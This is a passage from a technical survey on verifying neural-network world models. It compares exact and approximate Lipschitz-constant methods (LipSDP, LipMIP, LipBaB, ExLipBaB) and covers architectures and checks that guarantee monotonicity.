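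Xu and Sivaranjani tested how the bounds change as the ball shrinks. The table gives their results for a random network with five inputs and five layers of 128 neurons. The network uses leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 for negative inputs. The product bound is 67. The Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball is 0.235, which is a lower bound on the local constant.

| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
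| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 |
| 0.008 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

At the smallest radius shown, Acc and Fast match the Jacobian norm, so they are exact to the digits given. CF stays far above that norm, partly because its formula replaces every positive lower bound on a slope with zero, and so treats a neuron that is certainly on as one that might be off.

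The change can be sudden in deeper networks, because narrower ranges in one layer also narrow those in the next. With 30 layers, Acc's bound was about 85,000 at a radius of 0.2 and 0.009 at 0.04.

Smaller balls take much more computation, however. If each of the five inputs runs from 0 to 1, a cubic grid covers the region with 7,776 balls of radius 0.2, or about 17 million of radius 0.04. Acc took six seconds on a five-layer network about half as wide as this one. At that speed, the larger balls would take 13 hours and the smaller ones more than three years. CF took 0.04 seconds on the same network, so it would need about five minutes for the larger balls.

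A local bound can be looser than a global one. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested 20 random ReLU networks on a ball of radius 1, and the global bound from LipSDP-Neuron was smaller than Acc's local bound on 11 of them. LipSDP optimises all the multipliers together, while Acc chooses them one layer at a time, and Acc's narrower slope ranges don't always make up for that. On some of the other networks, Acc's bound was thousands of times smaller. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the smaller.

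### Exact constants by integer programming

Exact methods can also measure how loose the other bounds are, but they take too long on large networks, as the hardness results suggest.

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints

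l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua

make a agree with the sign of z. Computing the gradient also requires multiplying numbers by a, and linear constraints can express those products too. The solver then looks for the input with the largest gradient norm.

Because the program includes the input x itself, it covers only on-off patterns that some input produces. This excludes the pattern that would give g a slope of 2.

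LipMIP needs a bounded region, because otherwise l and u don't exist. It handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and an extension covers some others. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound is still valid. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic constraints instead. It obtains lower and upper bounds and gives conditions under which both equal the exact constant.

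Solving a semidefinite program can sometimes show that the resulting Lipschitz bound is exact. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adds multipliers that describe ReLU more accurately than the slope restriction does, and derives a test for exactness from the program's dual. The programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU neurons, so the paper first replaces such networks with a smaller model that behaves identically near the chosen input.

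### Exact constants by branch and bound

Bhowmick and colleagues' LipBaB divides the input space into regions until it finds the largest slope. For g it needs only two divisions. At first, each of the four neurons could be on or off, so the slope s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄ has an upper bound of 2. The algorithm first divides the line at x = −1, where the first neuron switches on. To the left every neuron is off and the slope is 0, while to the right the bound is still 2. It then divides the right-hand part at 0, where the second neuron switches on. Between −1 and 0 only the first neuron is on, so the slope is exactly 1. Above 0 the first two neurons cancel, leaving s₃ − s₄, which is at most 1 in size. The largest slope is therefore the 1 found between −1 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

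In a larger network, the algorithm always divides the region with the highest upper bound, using an undecided neuron from the first layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear in that region, so a flat boundary in the input space separates the inputs that turn the neuron on from those that leave it off. The algorithm checks whether each side contains any inputs and whether the division has also settled other neurons. Once no neuron in a region is undecided, the Jacobian is constant there, and its norm is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The algorithm can then discard every region whose upper bound is no higher than this lower bound. If time runs out, it still returns valid lower and upper bounds.

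Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends this to any continuous network made of linear pieces, including networks with sorting activations, and works in every p-norm. For MaxMin, the boundary between linear pieces lies where the two values in a pair are equal. Sorting larger groups takes more computation, because k values can come in k! orders. Splittgerber checked the program on four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper and reproduced the published constants to more than ten decimals.

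### Measured looseness

Splittgerber trained small networks on three public datasets without limiting the networks' Lipschitz constants. The networks predict the age of abalone (a shellfish), the quality of wine and the number of bicycles rented. They have 9 to 13 inputs, about as many as a world model of a simple robot. The table gives global Euclidean constants for the runs that finished.

| Data and hidden layers | Activation | Exact | LipSDP | Product | Time for exact value |
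|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | ReLU | 11.21 | — | 14.27 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 8.83 | 10.41 | 6 minutes |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | ReLU | 1.74 | 1.84 | 5.86 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.87 | 3.78 | 2 seconds |
| Wine, 24 and 24 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 4.70 | 6.10 | 6 minutes |
| Bicycles, 20, 16 and 8 | ReLU | 10,802 | — | 30,848 | 11 hours |

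The two dashes stand for results from LipSDP-Network, the version that Fazlyab and colleagues withdrew. Splittgerber used it for most of the ReLU networks and describes it as the most accurate version. It gave 5,895 for the bicycle network, barely half the exact constant, and 1.30 for the wine network with 12 neurons per layer, where the exact constant is 1.74. The false inequality it relies on can produce underestimates like these. The valid versions didn't converge on the bicycle network.

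The product bound was between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact constant. The valid LipSDP bounds were within 11% of the exact constant on the three wine networks but nearly twice the exact constant on the abalone network with MaxMin. If a world model with nine inputs had the same gap as the abalone network, using the exact constant instead of the LipSDP bound would reduce the number of grid cells by a factor of about 440.

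When the exact constant isn't available, researchers usually substitute the largest slope among sampled inputs, which can be misleading. Splittgerber computed the Jacobian at 5 million grid points for two of the wine networks. The largest norm was 1.677 for the ReLU network, close to the exact constant of 1.74, but only 1.629 for the larger MaxMin network, whose exact constant is 4.23. Based on the sampled maximum, LipSDP's bound of 4.70 for the MaxMin network would seem to be 2.9 times the true constant, but it is only 11% above it.

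Restricting the input region lowered this network's exact constant less than it lowered the bounds on Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks. With every input between −0.1 and 0.1, the exact constant was 3.32, only about a fifth below the global value, and ExLipBaB took 5 seconds instead of 6 minutes. Much of the steep fall in the bounds on the random networks may therefore come from the bounds becoming tighter, with the true constants falling much less.

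No exact constants are available for networks with dozens of layers, but the larger of two upper bounds is loose by at least the ratio between them. On Xu and Sivaranjani's random ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer, the product bound was 6 times the LipSDP-Neuron bound with 5 layers, 42 times with 10, about 1,600 times with 20 and about 11,500 times with 25. Width had much less effect, as the ratio at 20 layers was between 1,600 and 2,500 for every width from 10 to 60.

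The same comparison shows that the greedy search of Scaman and Virmaux can give estimates that are far too high as well as too low. On networks with 10 neurons per layer, its estimate was 1.8 times LipSDP-Neuron's certified bound at 5 layers and 84 times that bound at 25 layers.

These ratios also depend heavily on how the random weights are drawn. In the 2024 ECLipsE tests, the product bound for a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons was only 25% above LipSDP-Neuron's. Neither set of random networks is a good guide to how loose the bounds are for a trained world model.

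It is still unknown how loose LipSDP itself is on deep networks. For a random 60-layer network, Acc's bound over a ball of radius 5 was 1.7 × 10^14 and the Jacobian norm at the centre was 0.000006, so the true constant could be anywhere between the two.

Training greatly affects how loose the product bound is. Splittgerber trained 20 pairs of unconstrained networks to compute the absolute value. The ReLU networks had an average Lipschitz constant of 1.15 and an average product bound of 3.12, while the sorting networks averaged 1.01 and 1.62. Anil and colleagues capped the product when they trained their MNIST networks, and the product bound was at most about 25% too large.

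### Solver errors and rounding

A semidefinite solver stops when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. Its answer may leave the matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue, and then the argument in the previous section doesn't prove the bound. With one hidden layer, the repair is simple. Suppose no eigenvalue is below −ε. The quadratic expression behind the matrix is then at least −ε(‖d‖² + ‖w‖²). ReLU never increases a difference, so ‖w‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖d‖, and therefore

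‖W₂w‖² ≤ (ρ + ε(1 + ‖W₁‖²)) ‖d‖².

For g, an ε of one millionth raises the bound from 2 to 2.00000125.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local rechecks the matrix inequality after each layer, using the solver's multipliers. If the check fails, it takes that layer's multipliers from one of the simpler variants. CF's formula always gives valid multipliers, at least in exact arithmetic. Any multipliers that pass the check give a valid bound, so the bound's validity doesn't depend on the solver's accuracy. But the check also uses rounded numbers, so a strict proof would require the smallest eigenvalue to exceed a bound on the rounding error.

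Rounding matters for the ranges too. If a neuron's largest input is a tiny positive number but the computer rounds it to zero, the verifier will treat the neuron as always off and may leave out a slope that occurs. Rounding every range outwards prevents this but leaves a few more neurons undecided.

The exact methods give exact results only in exact arithmetic. The Lipschitz constant may come from a very thin region of the input space, and a program that rounds numbers may wrongly conclude that the region is empty. Splittgerber describes no safeguard against this. The computed values are good enough to measure how loose the bounds are, but a safety proof would need a version of the algorithm that controls rounding, as well as Murray's separate allowance for rounding when the network itself runs.

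### Larger networks and other architectures

In Splittgerber's tests, the largest network for which ExLipBaB finished had 48 hidden neurons. ExLipBaB hadn't finished after 12 hours on a ReLU network of the same size, or after 24 hours on the bicycle network with MaxMin. ECLipsE-Gen-Local handled networks of up to 70 layers of 120 neurons, or 8,400 neurons in all, in about 24 minutes with Acc and a few seconds with CF. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite verification at about 10,000 neurons.

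Bound propagation can handle larger networks. It also applies to convolutional layers, which use the same small set of weights at every position in an image, because they are still linear. Chiu and colleagues tested several methods on an image classifier with nine layers and about 65,000 neurons, measuring how often each could prove that no perturbation within a given Euclidean distance would change a correct classification. Three existing bound-propagation methods succeeded on between 2.5% and 6% of the images, while the simple product bound succeeded on 47.5%. Chiu and colleagues' own method, which uses one extra parameter per layer to correct for enclosing the Euclidean ball in a box, reached 63.5% and took 73 seconds per image. These results concern classifications rather than Lipschitz constants, but they show that a more elaborate method can do worse than the product bound if it uses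 the wrong shape of region.

Luo and colleagues note that a residual layer, which computes x + φ(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. This bound can be loose because x and φ(x) may partly cancel. If φ(x) = −0.5x, for example, the layer's constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual and convolutional networks to future work, and Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure.

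A recurrent network applies the same layers at every time step, so unrolling it for a fixed number of steps gives an ordinary deep network. A verifier can bound it in the same way, but 25 steps through one layer make a network as deep as the ones for which the product bound was thousands of times too large. The contracting models in the previous section avoid this problem because their architecture guarantees the bound.

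Transformers pose a different problem, because standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each item in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the simplest case, each token is a number, and the weight that token xᵢ gives to token xⱼ is proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). Take the three tokens 0, c and −c. The first gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts weight from −c to c, and its output rises with a slope of

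(1 + 2c²)/3.

The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It has no upper limit, because a small change in one token can shift the average between two other tokens that are arbitrarily far apart.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region, and the inputs of a physical model are usually bounded. Luo and colleagues list several upper bounds, one of which grows roughly like δ²√n for n tokens in a ball of large radius δ around zero. With 100 tokens, a radius of 10 and weight matrices scaled to norm 1, this bound is about 3,500 for a single attention layer. A grid check with a bound that large would need such small cells that it would be impractical for all but the simplest systems.

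## Networks that are monotone by construction

The corner check requires a monotone model but no Lipschitz bound. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee monotonicity, even if the real system is monotone and the model fits it closely. Where the true slope is nearly zero, a model can be accurate to a hundredth of a degree and still slope the wrong way. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for passivity, which means that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. A linear model of a passive linear system fit the test data to 99.6% but wasn't passive. An engineer can test a finished network for monotonicity, or choose an architecture that can represent only monotone functions.

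### Non-negative weights

The simplest such architecture has no negative weights and uses a non-decreasing activation, such as ReLU. If x ≤ y in every coordinate and W has no negative entries, then Wx + b ≤ Wy + b. The activation preserves this order, and so does every later layer.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) makes each weight the square of a free parameter, so training can't make it negative. If the model should be monotone only in some inputs, the first-layer weights on the other inputs can have any sign, but all later weights must still be non-negative.

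With ReLU, however, these networks can represent only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function, as does adding convex functions with non-negative weights. The model must therefore predict that each extra kilowatt of heating warms the room at least as much as the one before, although real heaters often have diminishing returns. Its output is also convex in inputs whose first-layer weights can be negative, such as the time of day, so it can't predict that the room is warmest in the afternoon and cooler before and after.

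Adding neurons doesn't help. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x on the interval from 0 to 1. The graph of a convex function can't rise above the straight line between its end points, so if the function is within e of √x at both ends, its value at x = 1/4 is at most 1/4 + e. The true value there is 1/2, so the error is at least 1/4 − e. Either e or 1/4 − e is at least 1/8, so every network of this kind is wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere on the interval.

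The test network g from the earlier sections is also monotone but not convex, because it levels off twice, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute it.

Sigmoid activations avoid the problem because they are convex for some inputs and concave for others. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that sigmoids make training harder, because their slopes are close to zero for most inputs. A network of sigmoids also has bounded outputs, so it can't continue a trend beyond the training data.

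### Minima and maxima

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, replaced activations with maxima and minima. The network computes several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ).

Maxima and minima both preserve order, so f is monotone. Sill proved that these networks can approximate any continuous, differentiable monotone function. They can represent g exactly as

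g(x) = min{ max(0, x + 1), max(1, x − 8), 2 }.

This form also gives a tight Lipschitz bound. The maximum or minimum of several functions can't change faster than the steepest of them, so the largest slope of any linear piece is a valid bound. For g, this bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

Training these networks often gets stuck because, at each input, only one linear function determines the output and the others receive no gradient. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions, which reduces the problem and keeps the approximation guarantee.

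### Look-up tables

A lattice is a table of values at the points of a regular grid, with interpolation in between. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) uses lattices to learn monotone functions. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) writes the function as

f(x) = Σ Φᵢ(x) θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the value stored at grid point i and Φᵢ(x) is its interpolation weight.

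A table for the heated room, with temperatures of 18 and 22 degrees and heating powers of 0 and 2 kilowatts, has four entries. They are 16.2 and 19.8 without heating, and 17.2 and 20.8 with 2 kilowatts. The function is monotone in temperature because 16.2 ≤ 19.8 and 17.2 ≤ 20.8. Between the entries, linear interpolation in each variable makes the slope in that variable a weighted average of the slopes along the cell's edges in the same direction. The slope can't be negative if none of these edges slopes downwards, and it can't exceed the slope of the steepest one. Comparing neighbouring entries therefore proves monotonicity and gives an exact bound on each partial derivative.

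With enough grid points, a lattice can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and it can approximate any monotone one while still satisfying the monotonicity constraints. But the table quickly becomes large. For the fourteen state variables of a robot arm, two grid points per variable require 16,384 entries and three require about 4.8 million. Each lattice has one output, so the model needs a separate table for every variable it predicts. Deep lattice networks, which You and others introduced in 2017, combine many small lattices instead. They also contain one-dimensional tables that rescale each input and linear layers with non-negative weights on the monotone inputs, as *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) describes. The whole network preserves order because every layer does.

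### Integrating a positive slope

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, learn the derivative instead of the function. An ordinary network p, whose only constraint is that its output is positive, gives the slope, and the prediction is

f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ p(t) dt.

If p is within ε of the true slope everywhere on the interval, then f is within ε times the interval's length of the true function, plus any error in c. An ordinary network can approximate any continuous positive slope, so f can approximate any function with such a slope.

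Both p and c can depend on other inputs, but f is then guaranteed to be monotone only in x. Extending the method to several monotone inputs is harder, because the slopes in different directions must belong to the same function. Summing one integral per input works but leaves out interactions between the inputs.

The proof also assumes an exact integral, but a computer usually approximates it from a few values of p. Suppose p is 1 up to t = 1 and then drops sharply to 0.1. The exact integral rises from 1.09 at x = 1.9 to 1.11 at x = 2.1. A midpoint rule that evaluates p only at x/2 gives 1.9 at the first point and 0.21 at the second, so the computed function decreases. A certificate would have to account for this error, or the network would have to use a p whose integral is known.

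### Activations that bend the other way

Reflecting ReLU through the origin gives −ReLU(−z), which equals min(z, 0). It never decreases, but it bends downwards where ReLU bends upwards. Together they can represent g without negative weights. The first layer computes ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 9). The second subtracts 1 from each and applies the reflected ReLU, and the output layer adds the results and 2. Every non-zero weight is 1, and the product bound is √2 · 1 · √2 = 2, half the original network's bound.

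Runje and Shankaranarayana use this idea in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2022). Their layer computes

h = ρ(W⁺x + b),

where W⁺ contains the absolute values of the weights, and ρ applies a convex activation to some neurons, its reflection to others and a bounded, S-shaped activation to the rest. For inputs in which the function should fall, the first layer uses negative absolute values, and for unconstrained inputs it leaves the weights alone. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed and bounded region. Sartor and colleagues note that this proof relies on the bounded activation alone and requires more layers as the number of inputs grows, although a few layers work well in practice.

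Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match a monotone function as closely as desired at any finite set of points. The result holds for any number of inputs and doesn't need a separate bounded activation, provided that successive activations level off on alternating sides, as ReLU does on the left and its reflection does on the right.

To see why, number the points in order of increasing value. If a later point has a higher value than an earlier one, it must exceed the earlier point in at least one coordinate, because the function is monotone. A neuron in the first layer can therefore separate the two with a threshold on that coordinate. For each point, the second layer combines these thresholds into a region that contains the point but no later one. The third layer combines these regions into new ones that each contain all the points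 from a given number onwards. The output layer adds a step for each new region, which produces a staircase with the right value at every point.

Matching the function at grid points also bounds the error between them, by the same argument as the corner check. In a cell with bottom corner a and top corner b, the function and the network both lie between the function's values at a and b, so the error is at most the difference between those values. But the theorem does not bound the network's slopes. The construction uses extremely steep steps, so a network built this way would have a very large Lipschitz constant.

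The same paper shows that a four-layer ReLU network whose weights are all zero or negative can approximate any monotone function, although one with non-negative weights can't. The network is still monotone because the sign changes from each pair of layers cancel, but every second ReLU acts as its reflection, −ReLU(−x). Such networks can be hard to train. If all the biases start at zero, the first layer outputs only zeros for any input with no negative coordinate, and the gradient vanishes.

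Sartor and colleagues therefore let the sign of each weight choose the activation. They split W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, and compute

h(x) = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

Raising x never lowers σ(x) and never raises σ(−x), and W⁻ reverses the second change, so the layer is monotone for any weights and needs no constraint during training. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, its mean squared error was 7.34, compared with 8.37 for Runje and Shankaranarayana's network, 10.14 for a min-max network and 13.34 for a deep lattice network. Three of the designs were within 0.3 of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. None of the five test datasets involved predicting a system's next state.

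### From a Lipschitz bound to monotonicity

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow negative weights everywhere. They start with a network g̃ whose partial derivatives all lie between −λ and λ, and add λ times the sum of the monotone inputs:

f(x) = g̃(x) + λ Σ xᵢ.

Each partial derivative of f with respect to a monotone input then lies between 0 and 2λ. Therefore f is monotone in those inputs and has a known Lipschitz bound. If some true slope exceeds 2λ, the engineer has to choose a larger λ.

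Suppose a cut-out prevents the heated room from exceeding 22 degrees, so that the next temperature is min(0.9T + 0.5u, 22). With λ = 0.5, the network has to learn what remains after subtracting 0.5T + 0.5u:

g̃(T, u) = min(0.4T, 22 − 0.5T − 0.5u).

Its slopes are 0.4 and 0 below the limit and both −0.5 at the limit, so all of them are allowed. Adding 0.5 to each gives the correct slopes of 0.9 and 0.5 below the limit and 0 at the limit.

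Bounding each partial derivative by λ is equivalent to requiring a Lipschitz constant of at most λ when the size of an input change is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Bounding the Euclidean length of the gradient by λ would also guarantee monotonicity, but it would exclude this function. At the temperature limit, the gradient of g̃ has length 0.71, which exceeds λ = 0.5. Raising λ doesn't help, because both slopes of g̃ must be −λ in a flat region, which gives a gradient of length 1.41λ.

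To enforce the limit, Nolte and colleagues bound the product of the layers' norms and use a sorting activation. The example needs only one sorted pair, 0.4T and 22 − 0.5T − 0.5u, and an output layer that selects the smaller value. Whether these weights are allowed depends on the choice of norms. One option they describe multiplies the largest absolute weight in the first layer by the largest sum of absolute weights entering a neuron in each later layer. This gives 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which equals the limit. Using the 1-norm for every layer gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because T affects both values in the pair, so these weights would exceed the limit.

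Sorting matters more here than in an ordinary Lipschitz network because g̃ must have its steepest allowed slope wherever the predicted output should be flat, and ReLU networks with capped layers do this poorly. With sorting and the first of these norms, the design can approximate any monotone function whose partial derivatives are at most 2λ. An experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has used this design since 2022 to decide which particle collisions to record. The design was also one of the three closely matched ones in the fuel-consumption test, with an error of 7.58.

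*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), an earlier paper on the same construction, warns that the guarantee applies only when the other inputs stay fixed. For example, warming a room lowers its relative humidity. If a building model takes relative humidity as an unconstrained input, its prediction may fall as the room warms, even if the model is constrained to increase with temperature.

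### How large the network must be

Mikulincer and Reichman study networks with non-negative weights and threshold activations, which output 0 or 1. With one hidden layer, these networks can't fit some monotone data. For example, suppose the output should be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). This is consistent with monotonicity because (1, 1) isn't below (2, 0) or (0, 2). Neurons that are on at (0, 0) are on at all four points, so they add a constant, which must cancel the output bias to give 0 at (0, 0). If any other neuron is on at (1, 1), the sum of its two weights reaches its threshold. Twice the larger weight is at least that sum, so the neuron is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). The outputs at those two points must therefore add up to at least 1, but both should be 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's example leaves out (0, 0), but a network with an output bias of −1 can fit the other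 three points.

They prove that four layers, counting the output layer, are always enough. A network with (d + 2)n neurons can fit any n monotone data points in d dimensions. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and the function has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, it can be approximated to within ε with

(d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d

neurons. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 800 neurons for two inputs and about 1.7 billion for six. The formula is an upper bound, and many functions need far fewer neurons, but it grows with dimension in the same way as a Lipschitz grid.

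Some of the growth is unavoidable. For certain sets of n points, the first layer of a monotone network needs n neurons, however many layers follow, while an unconstrained network can fit n points with a number of neurons proportional to √n. Mikulincer and Reichman also construct a monotone function that an unconstrained network can approximate with a number of neurons polynomial in d. But a threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some α > 0, to approximate the same function with error below 1/2.

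This function comes from a problem about graphs in circuit theory, and there is no reason to expect physical dynamics to resemble it. The lower bound also doesn't apply to Nolte and colleagues' design, which has negative weights. But it shows that requiring every neuron to be monotone can be much more restrictive than requiring only the whole network to be monotone.

### Monotone models of dynamics

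Most of these architectures were developed for tasks such as credit scoring, where the model makes a single prediction. In *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020) applied non-negative weights to models that predict a system's next state. They used both ReLU and its reflection, and reset negative weights to zero during training. They also trained a second network as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should fall at every step, to encourage the predictions to settle as the real system does.

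They tested this on two simulated systems. The first has two cooperating groups of animals in each of ten habitats, which gives 20 state variables. The second describes how a cell makes a protein through a chain of 20 enzymes, with 21 variables. Both are monotone only if the time step is short enough, since otherwise a larger population now could mean a smaller one at the next step. As printed, the protein equations contain a term that would make the system non-monotone, but this is probably a misprint.

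The table gives the error after 3,500 predicted steps, divided by the size of the true values. The models used either the latest state alone or the latest 100 states.

| System | States used | Monotone and stable | Monotone only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 1 | 0.097 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Populations | 100 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.197 |
| Protein | 1 | 0.554 | 0.629 | 2.24 |
| Protein | 100 | 0.033 | 0.175 | 0.038 |

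Combining monotonicity with the stability term gave the lowest error in every case. In the protein model, monotonicity alone greatly reduced the error with one state but more than quadrupled it with 100 states. For the populations, most of the improvement with one state came from the stability term.

None of these models is certified monotone. To make training easier, Wang and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons by learned factors. These factors can be negative, and the trained models occasionally violated monotonicity. Keeping the factors non-negative would restore the proof of monotonicity but might raise the errors.

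A model with memory must preserve order across time steps as well as layers. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, does this for a risk score whose memory holds only two numbers: the highest value so far and a weighted average that favours recent inputs. Raising any past input can't lower either number. In tests on simulated data, the memory reproduced many weighted averages and counts almost perfectly, but it tracked the lowest value so far poorly, even though that quantity is also monotone. A monotone memory can therefore still lack information that the prediction needs.

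For buildings, known physics can supply the signs. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe a model that treats heat flow between rooms like current through resistors. A model of this type for one room is

T' = T + au + b(T_out − T) + c(T_next − T) + p(sun, hour),

where T_out and T_next are the temperatures outdoors and in the next room, and p is an unconstrained network. If a, b and c are non-negative and b + c is at most 1, more heating or a higher temperature anywhere never lowers the prediction. The room used throughout has a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, with no neighbour and an outdoor temperature of zero. Applying the same formula to steps eleven times as long would raise b to 1.1, and a warmer room would then be predicted to end up colder.

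The physically consistent networks of Di Natale and colleagues similarly combine a small physical model with a neural network. The guarantee in the formula above depends on keeping the heating power and the temperatures out of p, so the response to heating is always linear. Replacing the linear terms with a monotone network would allow diminishing returns while keeping the signs.

### Another meaning of "monotone"

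In operator theory, a function f with as many outputs as inputs is monotone if

(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0

for all x and y. This means that the change in the output never points more than 90 degrees away from the change in the input. With one input and one output, it is the same as never decreasing. With more, neither property implies the other. A mass on a spring rotates its state by a small angle at each step, so it meets the operator condition, but it doesn't preserve order. Swapping two variables preserves order, but it turns a change of (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which points in exactly the opposite direction.

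Sivaranjani and colleagues use the order definition for dynamical systems and the operator definition for neural networks with several outputs. In their example of the operator definition, a neural network predicts the voltages in a power network from the reactive power supplied at each node. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. They compare an ordinary neural network with two that satisfy the operator definition by construction. The ordinary network had a mean squared error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. The other two had errors of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and were harder to train.

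The less accurate of the two constrained networks is the gradient of a strictly convex network. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) uses the same construction. The gradient of a strictly convex function always satisfies the operator condition, but it doesn't always preserve order. For example, the gradient of the strictly convex function x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² is (2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁), so raising x₁ lowers the second component.

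In the linear approximation of the power network, supplying more reactive power at one node never lowers the voltage at another, so the approximation is monotone in both senses. The trained neural network is guaranteed to have only the operator property. It could predict that the voltage at the second node falls, and checking only the corners of a box could then miss an unsafe prediction inside the box.

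## Checking monotonicity after training

An engineer may already have an accurate world model that was trained without a monotonicity constraint. To prove that the model is monotone on a box of inputs, the engineer must show that every relevant partial derivative is at least zero throughout the box. A single pair of inputs x ≤ y disproves monotonicity if the model's prediction is higher at x than at y.

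### The signs of the slopes

The quickest check uses only the weights. When every ReLU neuron on a path from an input to an output is on, the path adds the product of its weights to the slope. If no path has a negative product, the network is monotone. The test network g never decreases, but it fails this check because two of its four paths have a product of −1.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) counted such paths in four networks trained with its method for learning monotone functions. Between 28% and 43% of the paths had negative products, so the quick check would have rejected all four networks. For one hidden layer, the paper describes the check as requiring that W₂W₁ have no negative entries. This isn't enough, because each entry adds up several paths, and positive products can cancel negative ones. For example, the single entry of W₂W₁ for −ReLU(x)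 + ReLU(x − 1) is zero, but the function falls as x goes from 0 to 1.

Interval bounds on the Jacobian are more accurate because they account for neurons that are always on or always off in the region. If the range for a partial derivative starts at zero or above, that derivative is never negative. If the whole range is below zero, the network isn't monotone. A range that includes both signs is inconclusive, as with the slope of g, whose range over all inputs is [−2, 2].

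Splitting the input at −1, 0, 9 and 10 gives five pieces on which every neuron is either always on or always off, so the slope of g on each piece is known exactly. Every slope is 0 or 1 and g is continuous, so g is monotone. This is the branch and bound used for exact Lipschitz constants, but it can finish sooner. The verifier can discard a region once it proves that no slope there is negative, without finding the exact slopes, and can stop once it proves that any region has a negative slope.

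The number of regions can still grow exponentially. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies checking monotonicity as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result already established by earlier work on rules extracted from networks. A violation therefore has a short proof that software can check quickly, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP. Wurm also shows how to translate monotonicity into the equally hard problem of proving that a network's outputs stay within given limits, so an engineer can use an existing verifier without modifying it.

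### Minimising the slope with integer variables

Liu and colleagues search for the smallest slope with a mixed-integer program that gives each neuron an on-off variable z, as LipMIP does. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in input ℓ is

Σ aᵢ wᵢₗ zᵢ,

where wᵢₗ is the weight from the input to neuron i and aᵢ is the neuron's output weight. If the minimum over the box is at least zero, the network is monotone in that input. The solver doesn't have to find the exact minimum, because any lower bound that is at least zero is also a proof.

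For g on the interval from −2 to 12, the sum is z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄. Interval arithmetic allows the second and fourth neurons to be on while the other two are off, which gives −2. The program gives a minimum of 0. It excludes the −2 case because any x that turns on the second neuron also turns on the first.

The constraints allow either value of z when a neuron's input is zero. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but at x = 0 the program can turn the first neuron off and the second on, and it then reports a slope of −1. Such errors can make the method reject a monotone network, but can't make it accept a non-monotone one.

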